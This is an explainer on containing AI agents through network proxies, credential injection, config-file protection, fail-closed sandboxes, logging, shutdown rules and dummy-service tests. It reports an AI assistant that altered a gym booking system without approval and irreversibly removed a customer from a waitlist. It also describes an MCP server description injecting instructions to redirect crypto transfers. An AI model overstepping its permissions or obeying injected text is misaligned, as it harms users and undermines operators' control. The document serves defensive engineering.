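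The usual alternative to adding a login header at the proxy is to put a token in the sandbox, where the agent can read it and might leak it. An operator can reduce the damage from a leak by using identity tokens, which the agent exchanges for very short-lived access, but many services don't support that exchange. Adding the header at the proxy works with any service that accepts a login header, and the operator can choose a different credential for each sandbox.

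To intercept TLS traffic, Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside the sandbox. The sandbox trusts this authority by default. An operator can replace the network rules while the sandbox is running. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the sandbox downloads code and packages from two permitted hosts and then loses all web access. The support deployment closes its package route in the same way.

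Cloudflare's simplest credential example adds the secret to every request to a host, whatever the method or path. If the operator copied it unchanged, the support agent could do anything the ticket token permits. The proxy should therefore check the method and path before it adds the token. It should also pass redirects back to the agent instead of following them, which could send the token to a host outside the policy. The operator must also make sure that no permitted page repeats the request's headers in its response, because the agent could read the token there.

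### Misuse of a permitted API

An agent that never receives a credential can't copy it, but can still use it through the proxy. The support agent could send requests that each match the policy and still create 500 tickets, describe a minor fault as an emergency, or include one customer's private data in a ticket that another customer can read.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises organisations on cyber security, discusses a press report of an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Hiding the booking credential from the assistant would not have prevented this harm if its access already allowed those changes.

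The service itself has to enforce the rules its operator cares about. The gym's system could have rejected early bookings and let customers remove only themselves from a waiting list. For the support agent, the ticket API can accept one ticket per conversation, check that the account number matches the customer, and give the agent no way to close or delete tickets. These checks can't show whether a description is true, so staff still have to read the tickets critically.

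### Settings that the agent cannot edit

NVIDIA's security testers list nine controls and consider three mandatory: restricting network egress, blocking writes outside the agent's working folder, and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. They would not let a user approve an exception for configuration files through the agent's own interface. Anyone who wants to change one would have to edit it directly.

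This strictness is justified because programs outside the sandbox often read those files. An agent can stay within its permitted folder and still write a file that a more privileged program later acts on. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls this weakness a "trust handoff".

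GitLab's agent platform has a project file with this kind of power. The file can contain a setup script that runs before the sandbox starts. According to GitLab, the script can access the login token of whoever starts the task, even if someone else wrote the script. An agent that could change this file could therefore affect a colleague's next run.

GitLab reads the file only from the project's main branch, so an edit has no effect until someone merges it. GitLab advises projects to require a security reviewer's approval for each change. An administrator can also choose a strict mode, in which projects may block more domains but can't allow extra ones.

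In the support deployment, the policy is stored on the proxy's machine, where the agent has no account. NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox takes a similar approach to some settings. According to NVIDIA, the operator can update the network rules while the sandbox is running, but has to destroy and recreate the sandbox to change the account the agent runs under.

### Refusing to run without protection

A sandbox may fail to start because the system image is incompatible or the sandbox lacks a permission it needs. The operator has to decide in advance whether the agent should run without it. If the agent does run, users may not notice that the sandbox is missing.

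GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* says that GitLab wraps each agent task in Anthropic's sandbox software. If that software is missing or can't create a sandbox, GitLab by default runs the task without one and puts a warning in the job log. GitLab's network rules then have no effect, so the agent can contact any destination that the machine can. GitLab calls an automated task a flow, and its article on testing these rules warns that "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected".

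Since version 19.6, an administrator or group owner can make such tasks fail instead, and individual projects can't override the choice. But the check only confirms that a command with the right name exists. A project's own system image or setup script can change what that command does, so GitLab doesn't guarantee isolation for projects that supply either one. It recommends a separate firewall for jobs that might run without the sandbox.

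GitLab's default lets work continue, which can be reasonable for a task that handles no secrets and runs behind a firewall. But the support agent reads messages from strangers on a machine that can reach internal services. If its sandbox fails, the company loses little by sending customers to a person until someone repairs the sandbox.

The operator can also test the sandbox at every start instead of relying on a component being present. Before the agent sees a customer's message, a fixed script inside the sandbox tries to contact two test servers that the company owns, one permitted and one forbidden. The program stops if the permitted server doesn't answer or the script can reach the forbidden one. The proxy should likewise refuse all requests if it can't load the policy.

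Even a working sandbox may allow more network access than its operator expects. GitLab's sandbox always permits connections to localhost and to the name that containers use for the machine they run on, and an administrator can't remove either permission. Services on those machines should therefore require a login.

### Writing the policy automatically

The support policy is short enough to write by hand, but a company that uses dozens of MCP servers would have to work out what each one needs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tried to automate this. The system runs each server in a container that starts with no privileges. A manifest file lists the kinds of access the server may request, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and hosts.

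A language model drafts the manifest five times from the server's source code and documentation, and a second model combines the drafts. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular MCP servers. About 83% of the manifests listed outgoing network access, so operators will usually have to decide which hosts to allow.

Bühler and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.9%, but they measured it on only some of the 296 servers. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers and received no reply to 74% of them. The percentages they give correspond to 17 acceptances, four rejections and four discussions that were still open. The accuracy figure seems to be based on the 21 acceptances and rejections, since 17 out of 21 is 81%. Even if the developers who replied were typical, a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 92%.

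Two members of the team also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. They matched on 787 of 816 judgments, or 96.4%. Many of those judgments must have been easy, since few servers need a camera or Bluetooth. For someone installing a server, the more relevant result is that 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched completely and the other 20 needed at least one correction.

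The type of error in a manifest also matters. If the manifest omits a permission the server needs, part of the server stops working. This is safe at first, but a frustrated user may respond by granting far too much access. If the manifest includes an unnecessary permission, everything works, so nobody has a reason to check it. One developer rejected a manifest because it let the server read local files when it only needed to call APIs.

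Bühler and colleagues state that 23 of the 29 disagreements were omissions. However, they report lower precision (0.94) than recall (0.96), which would normally mean that unnecessary permissions were more common than missing ones. An operator should therefore check for both.

None of these figures measures whether a manifest names the right hosts, because the developers reviewed only the general kinds of access. A correct manifest for the ticket server would list network access, but the operator would still have to supply `tickets.example.internal`. The container looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and allows connections to the resulting addresses. It doesn't check methods or paths, so it can't replace the proxy.

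In tests with malicious servers, the container blocked a maps server that secretly switched to a different host. It didn't block a server whose description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers went through a service the policy allowed. The container added a few tenths of a second to each server's startup time and, on average, less than a millisecond to ordinary operations.

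### NVIDIA's controls and official guidance

ASD published the main official guidance on this subject, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In the summary, ASD tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. ASD added a list of recommended measures in July, which GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* also reports.

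| Subject | NVIDIA | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Required: block arbitrary sites | Isolate agents and strictly control interactions between systems |
| File writes | Required: block writes outside the working folder and to configuration files | Limit permissions to what the approved task needs |
| Secrets | Recommended: add them without sharing them with the agent | Strict privilege controls and strong identity management |
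| Human approval | Recommended: each time an action would break isolation | For high-impact or sensitive actions |
| Monitoring and logging | Not among its nine controls | Recommended |
| Adversarial testing | Not among its nine controls | Recommended at regular intervals |

The two sets of advice mostly fit together. NVIDIA focuses on prompt injection against coding agents and gives instructions an engineer can apply directly. It leaves users to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. ASD also considers agents that overstep with no attacker involved, as the gym assistant did, and asks whether an organisation should give an agent the task at all.

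A company that followed only NVIDIA's list could have a strong sandbox but no record of what the agent did with the ticket API. With only ASD's list, a company could claim to have limited the agent's permissions while leaving its configuration files writable. For the support agent, NVIDIA's three required controls are a sensible minimum before launch. The company can then follow ASD's advice by starting with a few customers and having staff review every ticket.

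### When to ask a person

NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval for every action that would break isolation, even though it recognises that people grow careless about approvals. It rejects the common option of approving an action once and allowing it from then on. Asking each time is practical only if such requests are rare, so NVIDIA recommends allowing routine destinations in advance and letting the company keep a list of forbidden ones that no user can approve.

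A GitLab beta feature sorts an agent's tools by what they do. By default, tools that read information run without approval, while tools that write or delete need approval each time. These defaults suit many tasks, but the operator still needs egress rules for tools that read, because they can leak secrets through URLs.

Requiring staff to approve every write would also work poorly for the support agent. If it creates 200 tickets a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, staff will spend over an hour a day on approvals and probably stop reading them carefully. Letting ordinary tickets through and asking only about unusual ones, such as a ticket that requests a refund, would work better. The approval screen should show the exact text the proxy will send and where it will send it, not the agent's description of them.

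GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* acknowledges that GitLab's less restricted modes depend mainly on human approval. The support agent's policy is designed so that a careless approval can let the agent send a bad ticket but not open a new network route.

### Logs and automatic shutdown

After an incident, investigators need to connect each request to a conversation and find out why the proxy allowed it. The proxy can record these fields for every request, including those it refuses:

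| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, conversation and customer account | Find everything that happened in one session |
| Program or tool that made the request | Distinguish the ticket tool from a script |
| Host, resolved address and port | Detect a name that led somewhere unexpected |
| Method, path and amount of data sent | Find possible uploads |
| Decision, matching rule and policy version | Find the rule that needs correcting |
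| Name of the credential, but not its value | Decide which token to revoke |

Products log different details about network requests. NVIDIA says OpenShell matches each connection to a permitted program, host and port, and logs all three when it refuses a connection. The log in Docker's experimental version summarises allowed and blocked requests, which helps an operator adjust a policy but may not be detailed enough to reconstruct one session. Cloudflare's sample code logs the full URL of each request it refuses. An operator who copies this code should remove query strings before logging URLs, because they may contain secrets.

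A single refused request is often harmless. InfoQ suggests watching for repeated failures followed by a different approach, along with unexpected commands and attempts to reach credentials. For package servers, GitLab also suggests alerts for unusually long connections and any call to an administration page.

The operator can turn the clearest of these signals into automatic shutdown rules. In the support deployment, one request to the metadata address or one connection that bypasses the proxy ends the session. Refused uploads end it only at the third, since an agent may try one bad idea and then follow the error message. These thresholds are starting points, and the operator should adjust them after seeing how often they interrupt harmless work.

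When a session triggers a rule, the proxy first stops forwarding its requests. It then revokes the session's tokens and freezes the sandbox so that investigators can examine it. The block must also apply to connections already open. Cloudflare applies new rules to the next request on an open connection, and OpenShell closes existing tunnels when an operator changes the rules for a web endpoint. The customer gets a message that a person will continue the conversation.

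Someone has to test the shutdown as well, since the automatic stop that OpenAI relied on in September failed.

### Testing the policy with dummy services

The company can test its policy on a copy of the deployment, set up on a separate network with fake customer data and tokens. Dummy servers stand in for the documentation site, package server, ticket API, metadata service and an unknown outside host. Each records the requests it receives.

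A fixed script should send the test requests from inside the sandbox. If a model sent them, it might refuse to send a forbidden one, and the operator wouldn't learn whether the network would have blocked it.

| Test | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Create a normal ticket | Succeeds | The dummy API received one request with the fake token |
| Send a DELETE request to the ticket API | Refused | The dummy API received nothing |
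| Contact the dummy metadata service | Refused | The dummy service received nothing |
| Upload a file to the unknown host | Refused | Neither the host nor its DNS server received anything |
| Connect without the proxy | Blocked | The firewall logged the attempt |
| Install a package after setup | Refused | The dummy package server received nothing |
| Start with the sandbox software missing | The agent doesn't start | No dummy server received anything |
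| Trigger the shutdown rule | The next permitted request fails | The proxy log shows how long the shutdown took |

The tests include a normal ticket because a proxy that blocked everything would pass all the tests for forbidden requests. After the tests, the operator should also search the sandbox for the fake tokens. If one turns up in a file, a setting or a response, the agent could have read it.

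GitLab recommends testing its sandbox with a task that prints its own evidence. This is a good way to find out which rules apply, but the dummy servers' records are stronger evidence because nothing in the sandbox can edit them. Docker's command for checking a host against the policy also works for a particular sandbox. Local rules may have no effect if the organisation manages the policy centrally, so the operator should confirm which policy is active. A policy check can't detect traffic that bypasses the proxy.

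Once written, the tests take little time to run, so the company can repeat them after every change to the policy, the sandbox software or the system image. The tests also need to change with the deployment. If the company later lets the agent look up orders, it should add a dummy order service and a test that requests another customer's order.
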